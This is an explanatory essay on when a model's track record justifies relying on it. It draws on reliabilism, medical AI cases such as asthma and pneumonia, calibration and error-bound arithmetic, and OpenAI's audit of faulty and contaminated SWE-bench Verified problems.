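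In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a good score alone does not justify believing a model's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, was 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán maintains that, however accurate the network was, they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of his face.

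Most people will agree with Durán about this case, but his answer weakens the claim that a record can replace reasons. He rejects the network partly because its score lacks the support of sound scientific practice, and judging whether it has that support requires reasons, though not reasons about the network's inner workings. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise the related objection that computational reliabilism relies on a field's established standards for using a model, but new models often unsettle those standards. Courts, for example, have not agreed on how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's risk score.

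### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in medicine by pointing out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium they were still uncertain why it stabilises mood.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial people at high risk of lung cancer developed it more often when they took beta-carotene and retinol.

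London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are poorly understood. He would restrict each model to the tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. Some writers have called the preference for interpretable but less accurate medical models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

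The history of medicine is good evidence that people can reasonably use something without knowing its mechanism, but the evidence for a drug is usually different from the evidence for a model. A drug trial assigns patients at random and measures whether those who take the drug do better. A test of a model often measures only whether its outputs match stored records, and patients may not benefit even when the outputs match. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the predictions of an AI that was better than most of them. London wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Grote and colleagues agree that these would be ideal but note that they are harder to run for models than for drugs.

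### What the rejected applicant can do with a record

An admissions model that is right about 90 percent of applicants might reject a woman because a clerk typed her GPA as 3.3 instead of 3.8. The 90 percent figure may be a good reason for the university to use the model, but it gives her no way to find the mistake.

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a broader right to explanation, arguing that people need information to stand up for their own interests. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the question of whether an institution should use a model from whether one decision should stand. Experts can answer much of the first question from the model's overall record, and the public is entitled to assurance that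 they have done so properly. To contest a decision, a person needs information about her own case that gives her sufficient grounds to demand that the institution revoke it.

One candidate is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result. If the university tells the applicant that a GPA of 3.7 would have got her in, she will realise something is wrong. But it could just as well tell her that she needed 40 more points on the GRE, and she would not discover the error. Huang and Grote find such explanations inefficient for detecting data errors, and propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own.

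Critics say that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than other institutions, or that most people could not interpret the explanations. These objections are somewhat persuasive against a demand to see how a network works, but much less so against letting the applicant see the facts the model used about her, which would be enough to correct the GPA.

### Testing on cases the model has not seen

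A model's record means little if it comes from the cases used to train the model. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep network trained on pure noise will fit its training data closely and then fail on new data. Developers therefore set aside some cases as a test set. If these are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, its success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

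This guarantee holds only for the first use of the test set. Suppose a team tests 20 models, each right 80 percent of the time, on the same 100 cases and reports the best score. If the models make their mistakes independently, that score will average about 87 percent, purely through luck. The team would need new cases to learn that the winner is no better than the rest.

Even an accurately reported success rate is hard to judge without a comparison. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.9 percent of the time.

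When a model states probabilities, a tester can also check its calibration by grouping cases with the same stated probability. Here are invented results for a model that predicted whether 1,000 past students would finish their degree:

| Stated chance of finishing | Students | Expected to finish | Finished | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 44 | 22% |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 114 | 38% |
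| 60% | 300 | 180 | 186 | 62% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 128 | 64% |

In groups of this size, chance typically moves the share by about 3 percentage points, so the first three rows fit well. The last row is off by 16 points. Someone who looked only at the totals, 500 expected and 472 actual, would probably miss this, yet the students in the last row are the ones an office would be most inclined to accept without further checking.

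Good calibration in a row can also hide errors that cancel out. If the 300 students in the 60 percent row came equally from two colleges, and 126 from the first finished but only 60 from the second, the model's forecast was far too low for the first college and far too high for the second. A tester finds this only if she thinks of splitting the row by college.

### What a clean record leaves open

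A model that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

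p ≈ 3/n

A model that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate of about 1 percent. A model with that rate would get through 300 cases without an error about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

The cases must also be independent. If 300 scans come from 30 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and an error rate of about 10 percent remains possible.

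By the same method, one error in 300 cases raises the limit only from about 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. That loss is hard to justify by counting errors alone, unless people had expected the model to be nearly perfect.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can pass all of these tests and still be dangerous. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a method based on a weighted sum.

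In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that a less accurate model, made of readable rules, included the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The researchers asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They saw asthma as a serious risk for pneumonia patients, so those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

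Suppose that 5 percent of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 15 percent would die at home. The hospital's records show only the 5 percent rate. A test on new patients from the same hospital would confirm that rate, and a model without the asthma rule would probably score worse. But if the hospital used the prediction to send these patients home, they would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The model's predictions would have been accurate because of that treatment, much as the doctor's typhoid predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

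The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they could not look inside to confirm it. They knew ways to correct a network for asthma, but decided against using one because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, a network could have learned such a pattern for pregnant women if they had also received especially aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

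When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to 14,199 of the patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

People often cite the case as an argument for interpretable models, and the readable rule did alert the researchers. London argues instead that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who should receive that care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) likewise describes such a model as good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

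London seems right about what went wrong, but his advice to test a model on the exact task it will perform is hard to follow here. It would mean sending some patients home on the model's recommendation and seeing whether they died. Reading the rule was much safer, although it helped only because the doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous.

### Carrying a record over to new cases

A record describes past cases, and people need some reason to expect the next ones to be similar. Grote and colleagues list several ways this expectation can fail. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms stopped being useful for predicting the disease. A model can also change the behaviour it predicts, as when investors act on a financial forecast. Or it can learn a shortcut, such as identifying a disease from notes in the margin of a medical image, and then fail at a hospital that doesn't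 write such notes.

Even if a model's error rates stay the same, its positive results can become much less trustworthy in a population where the trait it detects is rarer. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network correctly classified 95 percent of convicted or wanted people and 95 percent of everyone else. About 39 percent of their photographs showed convicted or wanted people, so about 92 percent of the faces it flagged would belong to that group. In a town where 1 percent of residents are convicted or wanted, the figure would be about 16 percent.

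Critics of reliabilism argue that someone must explain why a model is reliable before anyone relies on it in a new setting. A well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It could classify a whole set of photographs correctly and still mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that when a model depends on the wrong features, luck is built into the process, so a user may have a justified true belief without having knowledge.

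A reliabilist can reply that testing the model on photos of huskies in snow would expose the problem without explaining the network. This reply works when testers know which conditions might change and can create them. Otherwise, they have to rely on some understanding of why the model has worked so far. That understanding can come from knowledge of the subject as well as from the model. For example, anyone who knows how photographers work might guess that photos of wolves often include snow.

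### Rare but serious errors

In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4. But the number for Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large to fit in the space the software allowed. More flights of Ariane 4 would have improved the software's record without revealing the fault.

Humphreys sees a problem for any theory that measures reliability by the proportion of right answers. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) illustrates the problem with a program that recognises suspects' faces. If the program wrongly identifies one person after a long run of successes, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys would say people may have good reason to stop calling it reliable.

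Durán traces serious errors to a check that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification, in which people prove that a program does what its specification requires, would have caught the fault in the Ariane software. Engineers can learn what to fix by tracing a failure in this way, but before the launch they had no failure to trace back to the missing check.

Part of Humphreys's point is that a model that makes fewer errors can still cost more. A model that errs in 1 percent of cases, at $100 per error, loses an average of $1 per case, while one that errs in 0.1 percent, at $10,000 per error, loses $10. The kind of error can also be informative. If a face-recognition program matches a grown man to a photograph of a child, the mistake suggests that the program is using the wrong features and may be wrong in many other cases.

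### When the test itself is wrong

Developers of language models often report scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of test problems. One of the most widely used for programming was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems came from a real fault in public software, and a model solved a problem if its repair passed automatic tests that the model had no access to. Three software engineers had checked each problem.

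In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need | 35.5% |
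| The tests checked for features that the problem did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault but gave the function another name would fail the test.

The 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. The audit concentrated on problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct answers but not tests that accept wrong ones, because models would tend to pass those.

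OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning text for one of these, GPT-5.2 recalled when developers had added an option to the software that the tests required but the problem didn't ask for.

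Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. If a model can solve 60 percent of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 68 percent (0.8 × 60 + 20).

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent, and OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too.

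### Who can check the record

Few people who use a model can repeat an audit that needed six engineers for every problem, so they depend on evaluators, much as scientists depend on each other. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the whole result alone. He later stressed that this kind of knowledge depends on the expert being honest and careful as well as competent, because the reader can't check the evidence.

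Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, draws on Hardwig and others for the view that scientists can only trust agents who can take responsibility for what they do. This is a problem for opaque networks, because there may be nobody who understands everything a network has learned in training. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists don't need to trust the network if they know it is reliable, but they do need trustworthy people to have tested it properly. Its example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If this is right, Hardwig's questions about honesty and competence apply to the people who produced the network's record.

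In a 2001 paper, Goldman considered how a novice can choose between experts when she cannot judge the subject herself. He suggested that she look at how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, whether they have interests that could bias them, and how often they have been right before. People evaluating a model can use the same criteria.

Someone without training can follow parts of an evaluator's argument. She can see why it is unfair to require a function name that the problem never mentioned, even if she could not have found the fault herself. But she can't tell from a few well-chosen examples whether the engineers judged the other problems correctly.

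Agreement between evaluators adds evidence only if they made their assessments independently. Goldman pointed out that a follower who would repeat whatever his guru said adds no evidence to the guru's word. Similarly, if ten companies report scores on the same faulty benchmark, all ten scores share its faults. Results from ten laboratories that each wrote their own tests would be much better evidence.

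The novice can also ask who gains from the result. OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it benefits if their failures are blamed on faulty tests. But in the audit, OpenAI discredited a benchmark it had built itself and reported that its own model had seen the answers. Evaluators are usually more believable when their findings embarrass them. Still, a developer that chooses what to audit and publish has more control over its record than it would under an outside evaluator.

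An evaluator's qualifications and past success are easiest to use when the outcomes eventually become public. If an evaluator approved a bail model five years ago, a journalist can compare its predicted rate of missed court dates with the actual rate. Evaluators of new models rarely have many such results. An evaluator who has approved ten models, none of which later failed, could still have an error rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

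An admissions office can rely less on other people's tests of a model by testing it on the office's own former students, as long as the developer never had their files. With 300 former students, the office could estimate the model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points and see whether the model works for the kind of applicant the office receives. Detecting rare failures would take far more cases than one office has, so the office would still depend on someone else's tests for those.
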